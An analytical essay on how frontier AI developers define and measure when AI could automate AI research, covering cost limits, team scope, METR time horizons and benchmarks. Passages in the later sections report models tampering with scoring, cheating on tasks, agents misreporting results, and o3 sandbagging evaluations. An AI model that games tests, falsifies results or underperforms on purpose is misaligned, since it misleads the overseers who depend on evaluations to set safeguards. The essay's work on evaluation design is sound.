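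The answer also depends on which costs the developer includes. Suppose a team completes 1,000 tasks a year at $5,000 each. A model can attempt each task for $4,000 in computing power and succeeds half the time, so each success takes two attempts on average. A second AI system checks each attempt for $1,500 and reliably detects failures. The company also spends $3 million on building tools, which it spreads over one year's tasks.

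| Costs included | Cost per accepted result | Compared with the team |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the successful attempt | $4,000 | 0.8 times |
| Failed attempts as well | $8,000 | 1.6 times |
| Checking as well | $11,000 | 2.2 times |
| Tool-building as well | $14,000 | 2.8 times |

If the company counted only successful attempts, the model would be cheaper than the team and satisfy both clauses. With all costs included, it satisfies Anthropic's clause but fails Google's. Google's phrase "all-inclusive" most naturally covers computing power, checking and failed attempts, though its definition of the level doesn't list them. Anthropic's clause gives a number but doesn't specify which costs to include. A drafter should combine Anthropic's number with Google's inclusive approach and list the costs.

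A cost limit also sets a minimum success rate. Each checked attempt costs $5,500, excluding tools. If the limit is $25,000 per accepted result, five times what the team costs, the model has to succeed at least 22% of the time. If "approximately comparable" means no more than 25% above the team's cost, it has to succeed at least 88% of the time.

Anthropic's looser limit gives an earlier warning, which is useful if prices are falling. If the cost of a given capability halves every six months, a model that costs five times as much as people now will cost the same as people in about 14 months. A company might also pay the higher price immediately, since it can start more copies of a model much faster than it can hire good researchers.

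But a company that can afford the price may still lack the chips. If its research staff costs $1 billion a year, replacing them at five times the cost would take $5 billion of computing power, some of which it would otherwise use for experiments. The cost ratio also depends on researchers' pay. If the team's cost doubled to $10,000 a task, the model's cost would fall from 2.2 times the team's to 1.1 times, even if the model hadn't improved. The developer can prevent this by fixing the comparison to staff costs in a stated year, adjusted for inflation.

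### What a model could do and what people have used it to do

A model's abilities depend partly on the tools around it. Suppose a model can do half of a data team's tasks with the company's existing tools. Engineers then spend three months connecting it to more systems and adding automatic tests and a store of notes from past projects. It can now do all the tasks as well as the team does, but the team gives it only a third of them because few people trust it yet.

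If the threshold concerns what the model can do with existing tools, the model reaches it in June. If the threshold allows three months for building tools, the model had reached it in March, although nobody could have been sure of that then. If the threshold concerns what the company has used the model to do, the model hasn't reached it.

The verbs in the frameworks fall on different sides of these distinctions:

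| Level | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first route | "would be able to fully substitute" | What models could do, with no stated limit on tool-building |
| Anthropic, second route | "observe or expect" faster progress | The effect of using AI, now or in future |
| Google, automation | "can fully automate" | What the model can do, including with tools that developers are likely to build |
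| Google, acceleration | "has been used to accelerate" | What people have already done with it |
| OpenAI, High | Has the same impact as an assistant for every researcher | The effect of using it, though perhaps also the effect it could have |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | Is a superhuman research agent | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | Brings about faster improvement for several months | What people have already done with it |

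Google's entry for automation reflects how it tests models. Google tries to add suitable scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), extra computing power and other improvements to assess the systems people will probably build with the model. This is more cautious than testing the model alone, but it leaves open how many months of development to allow for.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, discusses an internal survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an employee at level L4 within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding or tools. The fixed period makes the question much clearer, but the answer is still a forecast, and METR pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated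 answers from such surveys.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR's later findings support this objection. By November, it had concluded that Anthropic was making about two years' progress in one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Human researchers remained in control, and much of the speed-up came from their use of AI as a research assistant. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

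Capability and use therefore need separate evidence. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks show a lot about what its models can do but not how much they speed up AI development, which requires evidence from inside the company. A replacement threshold should keep the verb "can" so that it still gives early warning, and should allow for a period of tool-building at least as long as the safeguards take to prepare. If better security would take six months to put in place, a threshold that allows only three months of tool-building could leave the company three months short.

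## Setting the threshold for one researcher, a team or a whole research staff

A threshold also has to state how many people's work the AI must take over, because a success rate or a cost limit applies to a particular amount of work. Developers' choices range from the work of one new employee to that of everyone who does research.

| Wording | Whose work the AI takes over | What people still do |
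|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | One "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | Every other job, including choosing the new hire's projects |
| OpenAI, High | Nobody's, but every researcher gets an assistant | The researchers' own work |
| Google, automation | "Any team of researchers" that improves AI capabilities | Depends on what "any" means |
| Anthropic, 2026, general description | "Large, top-tier teams" | Research outside those teams |
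| Anthropic, 2026, test | The "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Management, fundraising, buying hardware |

A threshold that covers more people does not necessarily require a more capable model. A model meets OpenAI's threshold by being a good assistant to everyone on the research staff, while Anthropic's 2025 threshold requires it to do everything that one researcher does.

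An entry-level researcher also depends on other people, who have usually chosen the project and built the tools, and who will check the result. A model could replace that researcher and still be of little use without senior colleagues, and even a thousand copies of it might need someone to tell them what to work on.

The right unit depends on the danger. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said the threats behind its entry-level threshold generally involved AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, and did not depend on anyone stealing the weights. One worker with enough access can do serious damage, so a single job was a reasonable unit. A single job is less suitable for detecting runaway acceleration, which would probably take a model that could do the work of at least a strong team. Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold in 2026.

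Anthropic's current entry describes the danger as AI that can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams, but its replacement test covers the company's whole research staff. A model that could replace only a 60-person training team would fit the description but fail the test. The test determines whether a model counts, so this one would count only if Anthropic also observed or expected a doubling in the pace of progress.

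### What "any team" means

The word "any" in Google's phrase can naturally be read as "every" or as "at least one". It means "every" in "she can beat any player in the club" and "at least one" in "the alarm sounds if any door opens". The grammar of Google's sentence resembles the chess example, but the sentence also states a condition for reaching a level, as the alarm example states a condition for the alarm to sound.

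Models could easily meet one reading of the threshold a year before another. Suppose a company's easiest team to replace does projects that take a skilled person one month, and its hardest does projects that take sixteen. Suppose also that a model can replace a team once the model's time horizon is as long as the team's projects. If horizons double every three and a half months, models reach the hardest team four doublings, or 14 months, after the easiest. The real gap could be longer, since the hardest team's work may be difficult for reasons other than its length.

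Each reading also depends on a single extreme team, so the company could change when the threshold is met by reorganising. If it gave two people their own team to convert data from one format to another, a fairly weak model might meet the "some team" version. One very unusual team could prevent models from meeting the "every team" version for years.

"Every team" is ambiguous, because a model might be able to replace any one team but not all of them at once. If replacing one team took 2% of the company's chips, replacing all 50 teams would use all the chips and leave none for experiments.

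Most of the evidence in Google's framework favours reading the threshold as "every team" rather than "some team". The framework recommends its strongest security at this threshold because a thief might quickly reach far more powerful capabilities. That is plausible for a model that can do every research team's work, but not for one that can only replace the people who convert data. The framework also recommends weaker security for its acceleration level. Under the "some team" reading, a model that automated one minor team and barely affected the pace of research could therefore need stronger security than one that had sped up the whole company.

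Google sets each critical level at the smallest set of capabilities sufficient to cause severe harm. If a model that could replace one excellent team could already cause such harm, a threshold that required replacing every team would be too high by that standard.

"Every team, taken one at a time" seems the best interpretation, but an outsider can't be sure. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by naming the teams. For example, it could list four teams whose work sets the pace of research and apply the threshold once a model can replace any one of them as it stood on a stated date. This would give an earlier warning than "every team", and a model that could replace only a team doing trivial work wouldn't trigger it.

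### How members' work combines

Even with a named team, it isn't obvious how its members' success adds up to the team's. The social psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks in his 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*. In an additive task, such as labelling examples, the group's output is the sum of its members' outputs. In a conjunctive task, such as a climb by people roped together, every member has to succeed. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a puzzle, only one member has to.

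Suppose each of five team members succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the company replaces one of them with an AI system that succeeds 50% of the time.

| Kind of task | Example from AI research | Five people | Four people and the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Labelling training examples | 80% of the work done | 74% |
| Conjunctive | A training run that needs data, code, hardware, monitoring and tests | 33% chance of success | 20% |
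| Disjunctive | Finding out why a run failed | 99.97% chance of success | 99.92% |

The same AI system barely affects the search for a fault but cuts the chance of a successful training run by more than a third. Steiner observed that real groups fall short of what their members could achieve because people coordinate badly or put in less effort.

Economists have a related model for conjunctive work. Michael Kremer published it in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. For a team of five, a simple version is

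*Y* = *A* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃ × *q*₄ × *q*₅

where *Y* is the team's output, *A* is what it would produce if everybody worked perfectly, and each *q* is the quality of one member's work on a scale from 0 to 1. If all five people work at 0.95, the team produces 0.95⁵, or 77% of the maximum.

If an AI system does four of the jobs at 0.99, better than the people, and the fifth at 0.4, average quality falls only from 0.95 to 0.87, but output falls to 0.99⁴ × 0.4, or 38%. The AI system would therefore produce about half as much as the team, despite being better than four of its five members.

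If the company keeps the fifth person instead, output rises to 91%, and that person becomes more valuable. A good worker in the fifth job, rather than the weak AI, adds 45 percentage points when the colleagues are human and 53 when they are AI. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes Autor making this point. He argued that when automation makes some steps of a process more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps gain value.

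Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can spend more time on the tasks machines leave them, and so do those tasks better. If the fifth person's quality rose from 0.95 to 0.98, the team would produce 94% of the maximum. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the number of workers machines displace depends on where the bottlenecks are, and indices that average the exposure of separate tasks will overstate it.

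The O-ring model overstates the damage done by one mistake in much research, because colleagues catch mistakes and repeat failed steps. But they can do this only if somebody recognises a poor result. A developer that reports how well an AI model does each job in a team should therefore give the lowest score as well as the average.

### Agents working on a whole project

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about how AI does on a whole project. The study gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was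 built for. An author of each original paper graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing credit. It could delegate work to other agents and get feedback from AI reviewers. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research.

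The agents did all the engineering. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' initial hypotheses were also good and resembled those the original authors had started with.

Even so, the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that the kind of solution it was looking for did not exist. The agents' own AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later raised, and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded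 by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

This closely resembles the team in which AI does four jobs well and one badly. A company that scored these agents as engineers might conclude that they could replace most of a research team, but the finished papers were not usable. The authors had also already chosen the question for the agents, an advantage that a team might not have.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the problem lay in one model or one set of tools. But two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written them, and some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and developers have since released more capable models. The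 most important limitation for a threshold is that a company's progress may depend less on original papers than on steady improvement against clear targets, which agents are much better at.

### Producing the team's output without filling its jobs

Conversely, AI may be able to replace a team even if it can't replace any one of its members. Suppose each of five people spends 30 hours a week on technical work and 10 hours explaining it to the others. An AI system can do the technical work but is very bad at explaining it to colleagues. In any one of the five jobs, it can do only 75% of the work. But if it does all five jobs, most of the explaining is no longer necessary, and it might produce everything the team did.

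Big teams spend much of their time coordinating. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Five people form 10 pairs, and 20 people form 190. If every pair needs one hour a week, each member of the smaller team spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week coordinating, and each member of the larger team spends 19. Companies avoid much of this by dividing people into groups with managers, but the managers' work is also coordination.

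AI could also replace some judgement by running many more experiments. A team that can run only three experiments has to choose them carefully. If an AI system can run all 200 plausible ones, choosing well matters much less. This works only when results are quick and easy to compare, so it suits tuning a training method better than deciding what kind of model to build.

Demirer and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model of how firms use AI. In the short run, a firm can only fit AI into existing jobs, but in the long run it can also redraw the jobs. Improvements in AI may change nothing for a while, until a small one makes a different arrangement of the work cheaper and the firm automates a whole sequence of steps at once. If so, a test that puts AI into one job at a time could show slow progress until shortly before the company no longer needs the team. A developer should also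 let engineers redesign the work, and test whether the redesigned system delivers what the team delivers.

One software company has already gone through part of such a reorganisation. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked staff to double the pull requests (proposed changes to code) that each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3 (2.09 times). Not all of that rise was due to AI. The paper's main estimate of the gain from AI, which is more cautious, is 1.46 times.

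Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with no human review therefore rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total also grew, the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

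Code quality did not obviously fall when developers merged code without careful human review. The share of changes they had to undo did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain. They studied one company with unusually large AI budgets, where developers chose when and how much to use AI.

Code for AI research shows some signs of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use and typically a somewhat smaller share of those that did, though weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. People reviewed less than 30% of the pull requests from contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", down from about 50% in early 2024.

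At the software company, a measure of one programmer's output would have shown a doubling, but a measure of the whole team would also have to include the reviewers, whose workload doubled. When an AI developer tests whether a redesigned system can replace a team, it should judge the finished work by the standard the team's reviewers applied before the team used AI. Otherwise, part of the apparent gain may come from less checking.

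### Many copies of one model

A company that can replace one researcher with AI can run more copies of that AI if it has enough chips. How much the copies add depends on the kind of work. A hundred copies can label nearly a hundred times as many examples as one. On a task that needs only one success, extra copies help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Suppose ten copies of a model check an experiment for a serious flaw, and each misses such flaws 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss the same flaw about six times in a million. But suppose the model never notices 20% of flaws, and each copy misses 12.5% of the rest. Each copy still misses 30% overall, but all ten miss the same flaw about 20% of the time. Adding another thousand copies would not help. Members of a human team also share blind spots, but probably fewer, because they had different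 teachers and worked on different projects.

In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent working on part of the project invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught it each time. These checks worked because the errors were factual and could be found in the records. Poor research judgement was harder to correct. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of Opus 4.8's failures even though a different company had trained it, so using several models may not remove the weaknesses they share.

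A threshold can state the number of copies directly. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a milestone called the "superhuman coder". The accompanying forecast defines this roughly as an AI system that a company could run in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each copy would, on average, complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

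For a company with 200 research engineers, that means 6,000 copies. At their speed, these copies would have the coding capacity of 180,000 engineers, each as fast as the company's current best. Unlike the frameworks, the definition limits how much computing power the AI may use, so a model that needed most of the company's chips would not count.

Multiplying copies by speed treats coding as an additive task, but 6,000 copies working on the same code would have to coordinate. The definition also excludes deciding what to build. The researcher in the earlier example spent 16 hours of her 40-hour week coding. If coding took no time, she would still have 24 hours of other work, so she would finish only 1.67 times as fast. A superhuman coder would not meet Anthropic's replacement test unless it could also do the scientists' work.

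Thirty copies per engineer, each working thirty times as fast, is also a very late threshold for triggering safeguards. A developer could lower the numbers, for example to one copy per engineer, working at a typical engineer's speed. If the number of copies the developer could afford and their speed each doubled every six months, it would reach this lower threshold about two and a half years earlier. The developer would still have to state how good the work must be, because unusable code should not count, however quickly it is written.

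### Whether a model or a system crosses the threshold

Each system that wrote the rejected papers combined a main agent, other agents it could start, software that tracked the work, and outside AI services that reviewed drafts. A company's own research system would probably be more complicated, perhaps using one model to plan, another to write code and a cheaper one to check results. The three models together might replace a team, though none of them could do so alone.

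Anthropic's wording allows for this, because Anthropic asks whether "our models" could replace the research staff. Google's framework refers in places to models "or systems", but Google assesses whether each model reaches a level. It counts different versions as the same model only if their abilities come mainly from the same original training. If three separately trained models shared a team's work, it isn't clear which of them would have reached the automation level.

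A company does better to apply the threshold to the whole system, then decide which parts need protection. To decide, it could replace each model in turn with the best one that anybody can download. If the system still does the team's work, stronger security for the original model achieves little. If the system fails, a thief would need that model, and the company should protect it accordingly. The company should run the same test on the software and stored notes that connect the models, because a thief might be able to use those with their own models.

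## Testing models on set research tasks

To estimate whether a model could replace a developer's research staff without removing the staff, testers use a suite, a fixed set of sample tasks that represents the work named in the threshold. The testers choose the tasks, time skilled people on them, run the model on the same tasks with good tools, score the results, and infer how the model would do on the rest of the work.

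That inference depends on the sample. Suppose coding takes 40% of a team's hours but makes up 80% of a suite, because coding tasks are easy to write and score. A model that succeeds on 90% of the coding tasks and 30% of the others scores 78% on the suite, but 54% if the testers weight the tasks by the team's hours. A developer with a good task list can choose its tests in proportion to hours, but evaluators without one have to rely on looser principles. METR's estimate of the trend in AI capabilities changed when it enlarged its main suite in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the change to adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

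### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes how it measures the length of a task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the influence of one slow person. If three people take 2, 4 and 16 hours, the task counts as about 5 hours long, although the ordinary average is 7.3. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

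METR then chooses suitable tools for the model on a separate set of practice tasks, and the model attempts each test task six times. Software and human reviewers look for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In a simple form, it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%, or *h* × 0.25^(1/*b*).

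METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, imply that *b* is about 0.58. With a slope this gentle, the model would still complete 31% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon. The curve also implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer that wants to know what work it could hand over should look at which tasks fall into each group.

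The formula assumes that doubling a task's length always makes it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily with length outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore does not show that models are improving at a constant rate.

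### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Shorter horizons are uncertain too. In the January estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The model would cross a 12-hour (720-minute) threshold at the upper end of that interval but not at the central estimate, so a framework with such a threshold would have to state which figure counts. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes under the new suite, mostly because METR had changed the tasks and partly because of random variation between runs.

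METR's horizons could also be too low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that the human times come only from people who succeeded. Suppose ten engineers each spend 8 hours on a task and four of them finish it. The task counts as 8 hours long, but the group spent 80 hours to get four results, or 20 hours per result. Only 40% of the engineers finished, so a model that completes the task half the time is more reliable than they are.

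*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that taking failed human attempts into account raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human completion times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

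This seems to favour thresholds based on how fast horizons grow, although the measured growth rate depends on the task suite. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when it changed the suite. A developer that used the doubling time as a threshold would have to keep the suite fixed or score the same models on both versions.

### Attempts that cheat

Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's system card for its 2025 model o3 describes a test in which METR asked the model to make a computation run faster on a particular chip. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by changing the timing functions to record an implausibly short run. Such attempts made up only about 1% of all attempts across METR's tests, and METR scored them as failures.

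For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, the 2026 estimates of the time horizon were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if these attempts count as failures than if they count as successes. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to about 16 months of progress if horizons double every three and a half months.

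When a model exploits a loophole in a task, it is better to close the loophole and run the task again than to score the attempt as a success or a failure. A replacement threshold should not count the attempt as a success, because a company could not replace an engineer with a model that falsifies its results. But scoring the model as incapable could delay a warning, since it might have been able to do the work honestly. Rerunning the task takes time, and a capable model may find another loophole.

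### Research-engineering tests in system cards

Developers also test models on specific AI research tasks and publish the scores in system cards. These tests are most useful for showing that a model hasn't reached a threshold. A model that can't speed up a short training program almost certainly can't replace a company's engineers, but one that can might still be unable to do most of their other work.

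METR's RE-Bench, an early standard published in November 2024, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. For comparison, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. This was evidence that agents were fast but gained less than people from extra time.

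The comparison is harder to interpret now, partly because METR let the human experts use language models, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes. People finish sooner with AI help, so the tasks look shorter and a model's measured horizon falls. An expert with a modern agent might finish some of the problems in minutes. A suite should therefore time people without AI or specify which AI they may use.

In OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. A language model grades the work against scoring guides with 8,316 items in total. The best agent scored about 21% at launch. On a smaller set of papers, doctoral students given 48 hours scored about 41%, while OpenAI's o1 scored about 27%. Replicating a paper covers far more of a research project than fixing a single program does, but the agent doesn't have to choose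 the question or the method. PaperBench also gives partial credit, so an agent could score 40% without fully replicating any paper.

Anthropic uses a narrower task, in which the model being tested has to speed up code that trains a small language model. Anthropic's models achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person needs 4 to 8 hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

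The later result, a 52-fold speed-up, is hard to convert into hours of human work. Anthropic's human comparison stops at a fourfold speed-up, which is two doublings that take a person 2 to 4 hours each. At that pace, the 5.7 doublings in a 52-fold speed-up would take 11 to 23 hours, but later doublings are probably harder because people tend to remove the obvious waste first. The result also depends on how slow the original code was. A company's main training code has already had years of expert attention, so the same model might speed it up by only a few percent.

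### Saturated tests and their replacements

A test saturates when the best models score so well that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule out that they have reached a threshold. Anthropic's task could no longer rule out a threshold once models passed the fourfold mark, even though their scores kept rising. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey instead.

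Flaws in a test can also make high scores meaningless. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing problems from public software projects, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A score much above 84% could therefore reflect memory more than skill.

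METR's time-horizon suite ran out of difficult tasks within months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts a forecaster's prediction that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Soon afterwards, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at around 12 hours. By May, METR had added the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

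METR's larger assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, also concludes that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

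Other people now estimate horizons indirectly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces Benjamin Todd's estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, based this on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. Such estimates are quick to produce, but they assume that the relationship between the index and the horizon still holds at task lengths with few direct measurements.

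### Why test scores can overstate automation

Most of METR's older tasks have a clear goal that a program can check. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on the same kind of task. A suite of such tasks will therefore tend to favour the work that companies can most easily train models to do. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It has also found that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which a program can pass even if no colleague would accept it.

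Test tasks also leave out what colleagues already know. METR's contractors are unfamiliar with the code, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Suppose an engineer who works with the code every day would be five times as fast. A model with a 10-hour horizon on METR's scale could then replace about 2 hours of that engineer's work, and only if it could also pick up the unwritten knowledge the engineer relies on. A developer should state whose hours it means, because an hour of its own researchers' work isn't equivalent to an hour of a contractor's.

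Short tasks also do not test some abilities that long projects require. A model that completes a day's work correctly may still be unable to keep a project coherent for two months, abandon a bad idea at the right time, or remember why somebody rejected an approach six weeks earlier.

Tests on real work give some idea of the gap between performance on set tasks and on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from tests are over 30 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. Part of that difference probably comes from measuring the horizons in different people's working time. Naam cites an estimate that experts in a particular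 field can be up to ten times as fast as METR's generally skilled programmers.

### Why test scores can understate capability

A model may fail a task because it has poor tools or because it reaches its token limit before it finishes. When METR moved its tests from its own software to a widely used alternative, o3's time horizon on the older tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The intervals overlap, so much of this could be chance, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the original software. A company with months to build tools around a model is likely to get more from it than an evaluator with two weeks.

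A model might also underperform on purpose, for example if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. OpenAI's o3 system card reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes sandbagged evaluations. In its own tests, METR saw nothing in o3's outputs to suggest deliberate sandbagging, but warned that the outputs would not necessarily reveal it. METR said that detecting sandbagging reliably will probably require examining the model's internal reasoning.

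Developers can also check test results against ordinary use. If researchers give a model harder work every month while its scores on the research tests stay flat, the developer should suspect a problem with the tests, the tools or the model before concluding that the model is safely below the threshold.

### A two-month horizon as the threshold

The LessWrong proposal to halt OpenAI's development at a two-month horizon would let the company plan its safeguards around a forecast date, but that date is much less definite than it looks. The table shows how long models would take to reach a two-month horizon from each of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol if horizons doubled every three and a half months.

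| Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Time to reach two months of working hours (350) | Time to reach two months of calendar hours (1,460) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 17 months | 25 months |
| 71 hours | 8 months | 15 months |
| 270 hours | 1 month | 9 months |

The choice of clock and scoring rule can therefore move the date by two years. A framework based on the proposal would have to specify both in advance.

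Evaluators would also need many more long tasks. If they made 20 tasks of 350 hours each (about two months of work) and paid three people $100 an hour to attempt each one, the attempts would take 21,000 hours and cost $2.1 million. If a model then completed half the tasks in one attempt each, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 28% and 72%. With a curve as gently sloped as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon could be anywhere from about 70 to 1,750 hours. With 100 tasks, the uncertainty would shrink to a factor of about two in either direction, and the cost would rise to $10.5 million. A leading AI company can afford that, but timing the people would take at least two months, during which horizons would grow by about half.

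Writing a conference paper, the project behind the figure, may not be a two-month task in METR's sense. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. Much of the work on a paper consists of experiments that could also run at the same time. A series of decisions about what to try next connects these experiments, and those decisions are the hardest part to score.

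Another gap is that METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and not for all of those. Its tracker listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without one. A company could use a model in its own research for months before METR published a figure, so the threshold would have to apply to unreleased models, and evaluators would need access to them.

The most serious problem is that models may reach the two-month threshold too late. When METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace had doubled, the best available models could, by Todd's estimate, do only tasks that take a person 30 to 40 hours, about a tenth of two working months.

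A time horizon is therefore more useful as an alert threshold, set at a length that evaluators can measure. An invented example might read:

The company starts a full assessment when the upper end of the confidence interval for any model's 50% time horizon reaches 100 working hours. This applies to models in internal use. An outside evaluator uses a fixed suite with at least 50 tasks of 40 hours or more, timed on people working without AI. If a model cheats on a task, the evaluator closes the loophole and runs the task again.

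In METR's January estimates, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. With an interval that wide, a model would trigger this alert at a central estimate of about 44 hours, roughly ten months before models reached 350 hours. The full assessment could then include the open-ended research that an automatic test can't score.

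## Measuring automation inside AI companies

A fixed set of test tasks leaves out much of a company's ordinary research, such as half-finished projects and work that relies on unwritten knowledge. A company can include this work by measuring how its own staff use AI. Google's framework gives another reason to do so. When Google tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, it has to allow for outsiders who might put far more effort than its testers into drawing out the model's abilities. Google doesn't expect outsiders to make that extra effort in AI research, so it may use its own progress there as evidence of how close a model is to the threshold.

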